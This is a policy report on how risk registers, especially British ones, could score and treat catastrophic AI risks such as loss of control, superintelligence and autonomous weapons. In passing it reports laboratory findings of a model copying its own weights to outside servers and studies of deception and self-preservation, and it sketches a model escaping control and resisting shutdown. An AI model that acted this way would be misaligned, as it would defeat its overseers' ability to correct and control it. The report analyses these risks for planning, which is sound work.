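# Risk-management frameworks for advanced AI and the place of superintelligence and autonomous weapons in near-term planning

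## What is the difference between flagging a risk and addressing it?

Risk management means finding out what could go wrong for an organisation, judging how likely and how serious it is, and doing something about it. Organisations usually keep the results in a risk register, which lists each risk's description, likelihood, impact and owner, and the measures taken. These registers have long included floods, fraud and pandemics, and advanced AI is a more recent addition. In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, spoke of future AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control", according to a House of Lords Library briefing for a parliamentary debate in January 2026.

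McCallum was flagging a risk. A body flags a risk when it names it in a register, report, law or filing. It addresses the risk when it also assesses it, assigns it an owner and puts funded measures in place, and someone tests those measures. Flagging a risk can take an afternoon, while addressing it takes money and people, often for years. The work is easiest to follow with a familiar hazard, such as a river flood.

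### The risk-management cycle

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes a sixteen-page general guide called *Risk management* (2018), or ISO 31000, which applies to any organisation in any industry. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which covers good effects as well as bad ones, though risk registers mostly record the bad ones. It cannot be used for certification. ISO confirmed the text in 2023 and now lists it for revision. British government departments work from the UK government's longer manual, *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, which draws on ISO 31000 and was last updated in June 2025.

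For a town on a river, the cycle begins when someone identifies the flood risk and records it as a cause, an event and a consequence: two weeks of rain, a river over its banks, and flooded homes without electricity. The UK government advises departments against recording the consequence alone, because that describes a symptom without its cause. The town then analyses the risk by estimating how likely the flood is and how much harm it would do, and evaluates it by comparing that estimate with what the town is prepared to bear. ISO groups identification, analysis and evaluation together as risk assessment.

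Risk treatment is whatever the town then does about the risk. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), written for public bodies that build or buy AI, lists four options: avoiding a risk, limiting it, transferring it or accepting it. For the town, avoiding the risk means building the houses somewhere else. Limiting it means building a wall to make a flood less likely, or installing pumps and warnings to make one less harmful. Transferring it means buying insurance so that another party bears part of the cost. Accepting it means living with the river as it is. The town then monitors the risk by reading the gauges, inspecting the wall and revisiting its estimates when the climate or the town changes. In practice, the steps overlap and repeat.

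Evaluating a risk means comparing the estimate with a risk tolerance, which is the most risk a body will accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity. The UK government's *Risk Appetite Guidance Note* (2021) observed that organisations often use "risk tolerance" and "risk appetite" interchangeably. It defined appetite as the level of risk at which an organisation aims to operate, and tolerance as the level at which it is willing to operate.

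Suppose engineers estimate a 2 per cent chance each year of a flood that enters 400 homes, and the council will tolerate no more than 1 per cent. The council therefore has to act. A wall that only a one-in-200-year flood would overtop reduces the chance to 0.5 per cent. This is the residual risk, the risk that remains after treatment. It is within tolerance, so the council can stop there, although 400 households still live with it. The calculation also assumes that the wall works. ISO defines a control as any measure that maintains or changes a risk, and notes that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

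### What a register entry holds

The Cabinet Office's *Fluvial flooding* shows how much a good risk entry can contain and what it can omit. It comes from an earlier edition of the National Risk Register, the British government's public list of the most serious risks to the country. The entry has an identification number, a theme, and scales for likelihood and impact. It describes a reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning the worst plausible version of an event after excluding highly unlikely extremes. In this scenario, a river overflows at night in a large urban area after two weeks of rain. Defences fail, people die, and some homes and businesses lose essential services for several weeks. The entry then describes milder and harsher variants, lists the capabilities a response would need, and forecasts that recovery would take more than two years.

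The entry also sets out who does what. The Environment Agency leads preparation and response, and shares any England-wide coordination with the environment department. Forecasters aim to give at least three days' warning, and more than 100 specialist rescue teams are on standby.

The entry has no field for a budget or for the date or result of an exercise, so a reader cannot tell whether England has paid for its flood defences or rehearsed its response. Within an organisation, the plan for treating a risk should make this clear. The UK government wants such a plan to set out why the organisation chose the option, what it will do, who is accountable, what resources the work needs, when it will start and finish, and which indicators would give early warning of trouble.

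### Five tests

Five questions turn the difference between flagging and addressing into something that can be checked, body by body:

1. Is the risk named? A document has to identify it specifically. "Extreme weather" does not name a river flood.
2. Is it assessed? The body has judged likelihood and impact for a stated scenario over a stated period.
3. Does it have an owner? A particular person or office answers for reducing the risk, which is more than keeping the entry up to date.
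4. Has the body treated it with funded measures? Money, staff and dates stand behind the plan.
5. Has anyone tested the measures? An exercise, inspection or trial has shown whether they work.

The scale is original to this report, although British guidance has a counterpart for each of its questions. The last question is similar to one in the Orange Book about how departments design and test contingency arrangements for high-impact risks.

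Now suppose the town's register lists a river flood as about 10 per cent likely over five years, with 400 homes affected. It names the owner as "all departments" and the measures as "explore options for a flood wall, subject to funding". There is an evacuation plan, but nobody has rehearsed it. The flood passes the first two tests and fails the other three. The entry is accurate, and a visitor who read it might think the council well prepared, but writing it has not made a flood any less likely.

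Official statistics can also blur the difference between flagging a risk and addressing it, by treating planned measures as certain. The UK government's *National assessment of flood and coastal erosion risk in England 2024* (2024) counts 3,500 properties in areas at risk of coastal erosion up to 2055. This is the residual risk if the authorities fund and carry out every action in the country's shoreline plans. If they carried out none of them, the number would be significantly higher.

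The council might fail the fourth test without neglecting the risk. It might compare the cost of a wall with the damage the wall would prevent, and decide to accept the risk. British guidance allows this, but the UK government's AI toolkit reserves acceptance for risks within tolerance. The council would therefore have to admit that it tolerates a flood risk of 2 per cent a year rather than 1. The risk would still be unaddressed under the five tests, but it would not be neglected, because the council would have recorded a decision that residents can read and dispute.

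### Acute risks, chronic risks and the planning horizon

The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) classes a flood as an acute risk, meaning a discrete event that calls for a sudden emergency response. Chronic risks are lasting problems that weaken the economy, security or way of life over many years, such as climate change or antibiotic resistance. The government includes the evolving impact of AI among them. It assesses chronic risks by a separate method, and its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 of them. Chronic risks can also affect acute ones, as when a warming climate makes floods more likely, so officials responsible for an acute risk must provide evidence of how chronic risks contribute to it.

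In British risk planning, "near-term" usually means two to five years. The UK government assesses the likelihood of malicious risks, such as cyber attacks, over the next two years, and of all other acute risks over the next five. It uses a shorter period for malicious risks because, it says, these threats can change much more quickly. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) also covers the next five years.

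A risk's estimated likelihood depends on the period over which it is assessed. If a flood has a constant chance *p* of happening in any year, its chance of happening at least once in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 2 per cent a year, that is about 4 per cent over two years, 10 per cent over five and 45 per cent over thirty. A planner can use this formula to convert a flood's likelihood from one period to another, but it doesn't work for a new technology, which has no constant yearly rate. An official who expects a dangerous kind of AI in eight years could honestly put its likelihood over the next five close to zero, even if preparing for it would take all eight. Some plans do look further ahead where the hazard moves slowly and fairly predictably. England's shoreline plans, for example, run to 2105.

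### Superintelligence, loss of control and autonomous weapons

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. The House of Lords Library called it hypothetical at the start of 2026, and it still does not exist at the end of the year. Planners have no past incidents to count and no system to try a safeguard on, so they cannot meet the fifth test directly. One treatment, avoidance, is available before superintelligence exists. ControlAI, a British campaign group backed by more than 100 parliamentarians, wants a legal ban on developing superintelligence because it fears that people would lose control of it.

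Loss of control concerns an AI system's behaviour rather than its intelligence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research synthesis prepared with help from over 100 experts, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition because it is narrow and covers only catastrophic cases. Others use the term more loosely. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect such events, treats loss of control as a matter of degree, so a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails technically counts. A body that flags "loss of control" without defining it could mean either a bypassed guardrail or a catastrophe.

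Loss of control could also mean something acute or chronic. The House of Lords Library describes an active route, in which an AI system undermines human control, and a passive one, in which people stop exercising proper oversight because the system's decisions are too fast or too opaque, or because competitors have already given up theirs. An emergency plan might work in an active case, but a passive one has no obvious moment at which to activate the plan.

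So far the evidence for loss of control consists of small-scale precursors. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that researchers had seen rudimentary forms of the relevant abilities in laboratories. In one study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers. Models that behaved in such ways typically failed at something basic or revealed what they were doing. A real loss of control would require several of these abilities together, over a long period, outside the laboratory. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated 19 studies of eight such properties, including strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade of the evidence and not a probability. No study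 scored high on whether its findings would carry over to real use, so the risk could be higher or lower than the studies suggest. The review covers only systems available by mid-2025, which makes it a weak guide to the models of December 2026.

Planners can still act on precursors. Researchers can run experiments on them, and organisations that deploy AI already decide what it can access, what it is permitted to do and how critical the systems it interacts with are. Bengio and colleagues treat those three choices as important influences on how likely and how severe a loss of control would be. No one yet knows whether a safeguard that holds against today's clumsy attempts would hold against a much more capable system.

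An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Such weapons are already in use. Some naval guns track and fire on incoming missiles once a crew has switched them to automatic, and some loitering munitions circle an area until they detect a radar and then dive on it. These weapons don't require superintelligence. They also don't require a loss of control in the sense above, since a commander chooses to activate them. Armed forces buy these systems deliberately and can test them, so planners are much less uncertain about whether the hazard will arrive than they are with superintelligence. The harder questions are which targets a machine may attack, under what conditions, and who is responsible when it hits the wrong one.

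## How can a register score a catastrophe that has never happened?

Engineers can estimate how often a river floods from decades of gauge readings, but nobody has a similar record for a loss of control over AI. A register still needs a likelihood and an impact for this risk, or the risk fails the second test. Registers usually record both on a grid called a risk matrix. The British government publishes how its matrix works, so it is a convenient one to try.

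### From a scenario to a square on the grid

In the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), each risk has an owner, usually a department, which scores it. The owner describes a reasonable worst-case scenario and estimates the percentage chance that it will happen at least once within the two-year or five-year assessment period. The likelihood score depends on which of five bands that percentage falls into. For malicious acts, officials first weigh the attacker's intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability, then turn that judgement into a percentage.

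The owner scores the scenario's impact from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions, ranging from human welfare to Britain's international relations, and combines these into a single score. The table gives the likelihood bands and some of the government's example indicators for impact.

| Score | Likelihood: chance within the period | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
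| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | above 25% | more than 1,000 | tens of billions |

The two scores are independent, so a risk can score 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact. Officials plot the risk as a dot on the grid, and on its own page they add lines from the dot to show how unsure they are.

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) keeps this design. Its accompanying guide has the same likelihood bands and the same two periods. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives the limits for a "moderate" impact as up to 200 deaths and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds, which also match the 2025 limits. But the guide describes the impact score a little differently, as driven by the most severe consequences across the seven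 dimensions. That would raise the score of a risk that is severe in one dimension and mild in the others.

The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) explains that both scales are logarithmic. Each step up multiplies the limits by about five, so one step of likelihood is worth about one step of impact. A 3 per cent chance of 600 deaths (likelihood 3, impact 4) and a 15 per cent chance of 120 deaths (likelihood 4, impact 3) both come to 18 expected deaths. This works well in the middle of the grid, where a planner can compare a heatwave with a rail crash, but it breaks down along the top edge, where loss of control belongs.

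### Loss of control as a register entry

An official writing the entry for loss of control over a frontier model has to start with a scenario. Guidance to risk owners that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence requires a worst case to be "challenging yet plausible" and to rest on background information such as intelligence reports, accurate datasets or historical precedent. The only precedents for loss of control are small ones from laboratories. An official who follows the guidance strictly will write a mild scenario in which a model copies itself to outside servers, and engineers spend several weeks and a few hundred million pounds removing it. That scenario scores 3 for impact. It isn't a loss of control under the narrow definition, because the engineers regain control at a bearable cost.

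A bolder official might write that the model disrupts power and payment systems for a month and several thousand people die. That scenario scores 5. Human extinction also scores 5, but it would probably never reach the scoring stage, because the method discards highly unlikely variations before anyone assesses them. The official therefore has to decide whether extinction is too unlikely to include before anyone has estimated its likelihood.

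The official must also choose the period over which to assess likelihood. The absence of a human attacker suggests the five-year period for accidents. But a model that deceives its developers and resists shutdown looks much like a malicious actor, and it makes sense to ask about intent, capability and vulnerability, which suggests the two-year period. If the official believes there is a 10 per cent chance over five years, spread evenly, the chance over two years is 1 − 0.9^(2/5), or about 4.1 per cent. The likelihood score drops from 4 to 3 even though the official's view of AI has not changed. Over thirty years, the same belief gives 47 per cent and a score of 5. The even spread is also doubtful, because if models become more dangerous each year, most of the five-year risk lies in the later years.

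The official then needs a probability. One source is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In May and June 2026 the institute asked its panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) how likely AI is to cause the deaths of more than 10 per cent of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance by 2030 at 0.08 per cent if AI progresses slowly and is still only a capable assistant by then, and at 1 per cent if it progresses rapidly and matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The question covers every way AI could directly cause such a catastrophe, including deliberate misuse, so the probability for loss of control alone should be lower.

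The institute also asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The experts' median estimates were a 62 per cent chance of such an event by 2050 and, if it happens at all, a 25 per cent chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 16 per cent by 2031, but this is only a rough guide because the product of two medians may not match any one expert's view.

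The next table applies the British bands to these answers. The first four rows use the institute's figures, and the last two use the assumed 10 per cent over five years.

| Event | Chance | Period | Likelihood score | Impact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity, slow progress | 0.08% | to 2030 | 1 | 5 |
| Same event, rapid progress | 1% | to 2030 | 2 or 3 | 5 |
| Same event, rapid progress | 5% | to 2050 | 3 or 4 | 5 |
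| AI kills 50 people or does $100bn of damage | about 16% | to 2031 | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Loss of control that kills thousands | 10% | five years | 4 | 5 |
| Same event, shorter period | 4.1% | two years | 3 | 5 |

The entry could go almost anywhere in the top row, depending on choices that the official could defend either way, and a single dot would hide this. But the government has already accepted a very wide range for another entry. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the 2026 register puts the likelihood of a large digital outage anywhere from 1 per cent to over 25 per cent, and its impact anywhere from moderate to catastrophic. That range covers nine of the grid's 25 squares.

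### Above a thousand deaths

A scenario with more than 1,000 deaths scores 5, the highest score. The upper limits for scores 1 to 4 are 8, 40, 200 and 1,000 deaths. If the government had kept multiplying the limit by five, a million deaths would score 9, the death of everyone in Britain 11 and human extinction 14. Because the scale stops at 5, a disaster that kills 2,000 people and one that kills 8 billion are in the same row. Familiar risks also share that row. In the 2026 matrix, a pandemic that makes half the population ill is in the same square as a failure of the water supply.

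The cap can also put risks in the wrong order. An industrial disaster with a 15 per cent chance of killing 2,000 people in Britain would have an expected toll of 300. The lowest figure in the table is a 0.08 per cent chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity. If Britain suffered in proportion, about 6.9 million people there would die, so the expected toll is about 5,500, some eighteen times that of the industrial disaster. On the matrix, however, both risks score 5 for impact, while the industrial disaster scores 4 for likelihood and the AI catastrophe scores 1, so the industrial disaster looks far more pressing.

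There is still a decent case for the cap. The register exists mainly to help people prepare for emergencies, and the government plans for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or the loss of electricity. A hospital that is full at 5,000 casualties would gain little from a scale that runs to 14. An uncapped scale is also easy to abuse. Anyone could move a favourite risk to the top by multiplying 8 billion deaths by a small probability of their own choosing, and nobody has the evidence to tell 0.08 per cent from 0.008 per cent.

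The matrix is therefore a fair guide to what the emergency services should rehearse, but a poor guide to how much a government should spend on prevention. The register already splits some risks into lettered scenarios (coastal, river and surface-water flooding were 51a, 51b and 51c in 2025), so a modest improvement within the existing rules would be to list recoverable and unrecoverable loss of control separately. Both would still share a row of the matrix, but readers could at least see that they were different.

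### Eighteen risks at 10 per cent

A Delphi study published in June 2026 by the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, produced much higher numbers. In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that 272 specialists from 37 countries considered 24 kinds of AI risk.

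The panel went through three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm the risk might cause in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations keep their existing practices and add no measures specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to deal with the risks.

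Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. All 24 stayed above 5 per cent.

A 10 per cent chance over five years is about 2.1 per cent a year at a constant rate (1 − 0.9^(1/5)). That is close to the annual chance of the flood described earlier, which threatened 400 homes in a riverside town. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most established risk frameworks would class such odds of a catastrophe as intolerable and require someone to reduce them. The panel's average for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5 per cent under business as usual to 12 per cent with mitigations. Both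 figures lie in the British matrix's band from 5 to 25 per cent, so a policy that nearly halved the risk would leave its score at 4.

The study counted an outcome as a catastrophe if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable harm such as a collapse of democratic norms or privacy. A million people is about one in 8,000 of those alive, so the study provides no estimate of extinction risk. Other sources use different thresholds, so percentages cannot be meaningfully compared across these works without checking what each counts as catastrophic. "Catastrophic" starts at about 1,000 deaths in the British register and at more than 800 million in the Forecasting Research Institute's question. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order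 as examples.

The categories also make it hard to score some risks separately. Autonomous weapons share a category with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The panel put that whole category at 21 per cent under business as usual, and nobody can extract a figure for autonomous weapons from it. Loss of control is spread over at least two categories: dangerous capabilities, which also covers misuse by people, and AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones. Eighteen independent risks at 10 per cent each would give an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe, but the researchers warned against combining the risks because the categories overlap and one disaster could count under several.

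The estimates also depend on who answered. Some experts nominated themselves and others came through colleagues. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 completed the survey. Each expert rated only the risks in their own field, and people seldom spend years studying a danger they consider trivial. In earlier forecasting tournaments, subject specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher odds than superforecasters did. The reported figures are also averages, so a few high estimates can raise them considerably. If nine experts say 1 per cent and a tenth says 91 per cent, the average is 10 per cent.

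The way the researchers asked the question probably also raised the numbers. The risks that stayed above 5 per cent with mitigations include exposure to toxic content and unequal performance across groups. Neither seems able to kill a million people by 2030. Experts may have had intangible harms in mind, or they may have been reluctant to leave any of the five boxes empty. In either case, the 5 per cent seems to be a minimum produced by the question's format more than a finding about toxic content.

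As a rough check, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave answers that imply about a 16 per cent chance by 2031 of any AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The Delphi panel gave 21.5 per cent to dangerous capabilities alone, where the threshold was a million deaths or the same $100 billion. Intangible harms may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

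The Delphi percentages are therefore better evidence of how worried specialists are than of how often catastrophes will happen, but they can still be useful in a register. Even if the panel exaggerated tenfold, the estimate for many of the risks would be about 1 to 2 per cent over five years, at the highest impact score. The 2026 register gives plenty of space to emergencies no more likely than that.

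### Two years, three years or 2050

A register with a fixed period also needs some idea of when a risk might arrive, and for AI the answers vary widely. For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum surveyed experts and leaders on the severity of global risks. Their responses placed adverse outcomes of AI 30th over the next two years and fifth over the next ten. A company could therefore cite the report to put AI near the bottom or the top of its list, depending on whether it plans two or ten years ahead. The rankings compare the perceived severity of risks, so they provide no probability to enter in a matrix.

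The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, reports forecasts of when AI might outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Five months later, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, gave a far more urgent warning at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Forbes Australia quoted him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

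The two forecasts are more than twenty years apart, but they concern different events. The institute asked when AI will reach a very broad level of competence, while Christiano was talking about AI systems seizing power. AI could become broadly competent without taking over, and it might be able to take over with much less than mastery of every desk job if it were good enough at hacking, persuasion and AI research. A median of 2050 also means a 50% chance that AI reaches broad competence before then. Someone could therefore accept the institute's median and still share much of Christiano's alarm.

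They would then have to turn the alarm into a number. Christiano's "high" could mean a likelihood score of 4 or 5. His three-year timeframe also falls between the register's two periods, so an official who used the two-year one would leave out the third year he was worried about.

Forecast dates also change. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks individual forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability across most mental work. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved their dates later during 2025, and Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again in 2026. By the time of the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the group's dates had moved slightly earlier still. The group also uses a different milestone, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company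 would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to code.

An entry that relies on one expert's date can therefore be out of date within a year. The British government now reassesses its risks on a rolling basis, which helps. Knowing the date also matters less to a planner than knowing the latest point at which preparation can start. Waiting for forecasters to agree on 2050 or 2029 is risky if the safeguards take years to build.

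### Working without a single score

The British government has already stopped using the matrix for chronic risks, including the impacts of AI. It argued in the 2025 register that the usual probabilistic assessment is less effective for these risks because they are systemic and enduring, and it turned to futures and systems thinking. Scenario analysis is one such method. Planners write several distinct accounts of the coming years and check how a plan would fare in each. They don't have to say which account is most likely, and they can look for measures that help in all of them.

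The Forecasting Research Institute's slow and rapid futures show what scenarios add. The median expert attributes about 30 per cent of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI in the slow future, and about 67 per cent in the rapid one. A single blended figure would have hidden how much the estimate depends on the pace of progress. But scenarios alone don't rank risks, so they don't help a finance minister choose between flood walls and AI safeguards. A vivid scenario can also seem more likely than a dull one merely because it has more detail.

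Causal pathway modelling breaks a catastrophe into steps. For each of six catastrophic risks, Chin identifies a hazard, an event and a consequence, then maps how the hazard could lead to the consequence. For biological and similar weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, which resemble the active and passive routes described earlier.

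Chin's pathways are qualitative, but a planner can attach numbers to one. For a sudden loss of control, a simple version is

P = *a* × *b* × *c* × *d*,

where *a* is the chance that a model tries to escape its developer's control, *b* the chance that it succeeds if it tries, *c* the chance that it keeps running outside if it succeeds, and *d* the chance that it then causes mass deaths before anyone stops it. With made-up values of 50, 20, 20 and 10 per cent, P is 0.2 per cent, on the border between likelihood scores 1 and 2. If all four are twice as high, P is 3.2 per cent, a score of 3. Being wrong by a factor of two at each step makes the answer wrong by a factor of sixteen.

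The separate probabilities in a pathway are more useful than their product. Researchers can test *b* in a laboratory with today's models, but they can't test "the probability of catastrophe" that way. A planner can also see that halving any one of the four probabilities halves the product, and can look for the easiest one to halve.

However, the product covers only the route that someone thought of, and every other route adds to the risk. The steps are also linked. A model clever enough to break out of a well-defended company is probably good at staying hidden afterwards, so anyone who estimates *c* from ordinary models will set it too low. Chin acknowledges the deeper difficulty that small failures in complex, tightly connected systems can combine in ways that a flowchart leaves out. Gradual loss of control may well happen this way.

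Capability thresholds avoid probability almost entirely. Testers measure whether an AI model can do something dangerous, such as give real help with a biological weapon, and a positive result triggers stronger safeguards. A town uses the same kind of rule when it closes its flood gates once the river reaches a set mark, whatever the forecast. Chin notes that leading developers usually base their tests on biological weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control.

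With a threshold, planners don't have to choose between 2029 and 2050, and outsiders can check whether a developer did what it had promised once a model crossed the threshold. But a threshold is based on the ability to do harm, so it can't show how many deaths the safeguards would prevent or what those safeguards are worth. Somebody also has to set it low enough for the safeguards to take effect in time. Thresholds work badly for autonomous weapons, because an army that buys one wants the dangerous ability. They are not much better for gradual loss of control, which could come from ordinary models that pass every test.

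A register could combine a threshold with a score. An entry for sudden loss of control might set the likelihood at 1 while no model can break out of a well-secured system and keep itself running, and at 3 or 4 once one can. A new assessment would be due as soon as a developer or government tester reported that ability. The scores would still be guesses, but the owner of the risk would know in advance what finding should change them and could have money and staff ready.

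## Where do governments record catastrophic AI risk?

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has set up a specialist risk register that includes loss of control over AI. It is separate from the National Risk Register. Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) pointed to the DSIT register in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, when an MP asked whether loss of control would be added to the national one.

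The choice of document matters because the British government uses one assessment in particular to plan for emergencies. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), officials use the classified National Security Risk Assessment to prepare for the most severe risks, such as floods, pandemics, terrorist attacks and armed conflict. Each risk in it has a lead department, which must ensure that suitable plans exist for response and recovery. The National Risk Register is the public version of this assessment. Chronic risks have their own document, and DSIT's AI risk register is separate from all three.

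### Two listings in one year

AI first appeared in the National Risk Register in 2023, although the register dates from 2008, according to Tech Monitor. The publication also reported that critics accused ministers of not knowing how to respond to AI's dangers. The government listed AI as a chronic risk in a few pages after the risk matrix, so AI did not appear on the matrix.

That autumn DSIT set up the Central AI Risk Function, a team of policymakers and AI experts. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Feryal Clark (2024) told MPs that one of the team's main jobs is to maintain the AI risk register, which identifies individual risks that could affect Britain.

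MPs soon asked what happened after a risk was listed in the new register. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Saqib Bhatti (2024), then a junior minister at DSIT, explained that the team that keeps the register assesses risks, monitors them and identifies an owner for each somewhere in government. DSIT handles only the measures that cut across departments. When another MP asked whether the department had a deadline for acting on a listed risk, Bhatti replied that the right plan depends on the nature of the risk and that in many cases DSIT is not the lead department. The team can therefore record a risk but depend on another department to act on it.

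The public could not easily check the UK government's AI risk register. In early 2024 DSIT promised to begin publishing it that spring, according to an answer on Parallel Parliament, a website that collects parliamentary records. In September, after a change of government, an MP asked whether the new science secretary planned to introduce an AI risk register, and Clark replied that one had existed since 2023. In December a peer asked whether ministers still intended to introduce it, and Lord Vallance gave much the same answer in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). These questions suggest that the two members of Parliament could not look the register up.

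### What the Chronic Risks Analysis covers

In July 2025 the UK government published the Chronic Risks Analysis, its first dedicated assessment of medium- and long-term risks. It includes a four-page entry on AI that concentrates on frontier AI.

Most of the entry is about what people might do with AI or the side effects it might have on society. It covers biased decisions, poisoned training data, disinformation, fraud, child sexual abuse material and easier cyberattacks. It also covers job losses, the resulting fall in income tax receipts, and rising energy use. In the short term, the UK government expected openly available models to help less skilled attackers. Over the longer term, it was unsure how many jobs AI would displace, and it feared an arms race between countries seeking an economic and military advantage.

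The entry does not mention loss of control, superintelligence or autonomous weapons, which might choose their own targets. The closest it comes to the first two is a remark that rapid advances could outpace safety measures. It does mention an arms race, the nearest topic to autonomous weapons, but the concern described is that a race would make countries less likely to agree on how to manage misuse.

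A diagram at the end of the entry links AI to seven other risks. Two are acute: cyberattacks, and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The others are organised crime, fraud, disinformation, harm to vulnerable people and the dominance of large technology companies. The analysis therefore presents AI as both a risk in itself and something that worsens other risks. None of the seven links starts with an AI system acting against the people who run it.

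The omission is odd because the method could have accommodated such a scenario. The National Risk Register leaves out highly unlikely extremes and looks no more than five years ahead, but the Chronic Risks Analysis advises organisations to imagine how risks could combine over 20 years and beyond, and to begin with a session in which they reject no idea as too improbable. A document like this would be the most suitable place in British risk planning to consider superintelligence. The analysis only reflects the position in mid-2025, however, and the government plans a new one before the end of this Parliament.

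The entry also gives examples of mitigations, including the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, and a laboratory for AI security research announced in 2024. According to the analysis, these examples may not represent current policy. The entry passes the first of the five tests for the risks it lists, but it does not identify who is responsible for any of them or include a budget or deadline.

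### The answer of 25 February 2026

By early 2026, members of both Houses were asking specifically about loss of control. Westminster Brief recorded a Lords exchange in January in which a peer quoted the AI Security Institute's warning of a possible "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" over advanced AI. The House of Lords Library noted that the current and previous governments had acknowledged the risk and supported work to reduce it.

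Jarvis answered the following month that the government keeps the scenarios in the National Risk Register under review so that they are the most appropriate ones for emergency preparedness. He pointed out that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the Chronic Risks Analysis covered it. He added that DSIT's AI risk register spans "the full spectrum of AI risks", including loss-of-control scenarios.

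Jarvis did not say whether the next edition would include them. The AI entry in the Chronic Risks Analysis doesn't mention loss of control, which also weakens his second point. Of the documents he named as covering AI, only DSIT's register was a specific answer to the question, and he gave no likelihood, impact or owner for its scenarios.

The scenarios also depend on what each department means by loss of control. Another MP asked DSIT how it defined the term and whether other departments used the same definition. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, began his reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), with models that behave in "unintended or unforeseen ways", which could describe anything from a nuisance to a disaster. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) described the risk as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight. That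 is much broader than the catastrophic definition, so two departments could record the same risk and prepare for different events.

### The register of July 2026

The next edition of the National Risk Register, published on 14 July 2026, has 95 entries, of which 87 are standalone risks and eight are linked scenarios. Defence Online (2026) counted seven new risks and one removal, a disruption to Russian gas supplies, on which Britain no longer depends.

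The UK government's guide to the register describes these additions:

- a cyberattack on water infrastructure
- a cyberattack on data infrastructure
- a disruption to data infrastructure from other causes
- a "digital resilience failure", based on lessons from the global IT outage of July 2024
- interference in British democracy
- serious disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the gas transmission network

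Defence Online and Infosecurity Magazine also report a new entry for a cyberattack on police systems, but the guide has no entry under that name.

Loss of control and autonomous weapons are not among the additions or the risks that the guide identifies as the most significant facing the country. The guide doesn't name all 95 entries, so the register may still include them. But if the government had responded to the February question by adding a loss-of-control scenario, the guide's account of what had changed in technology and AI would have been the natural place to mention it.

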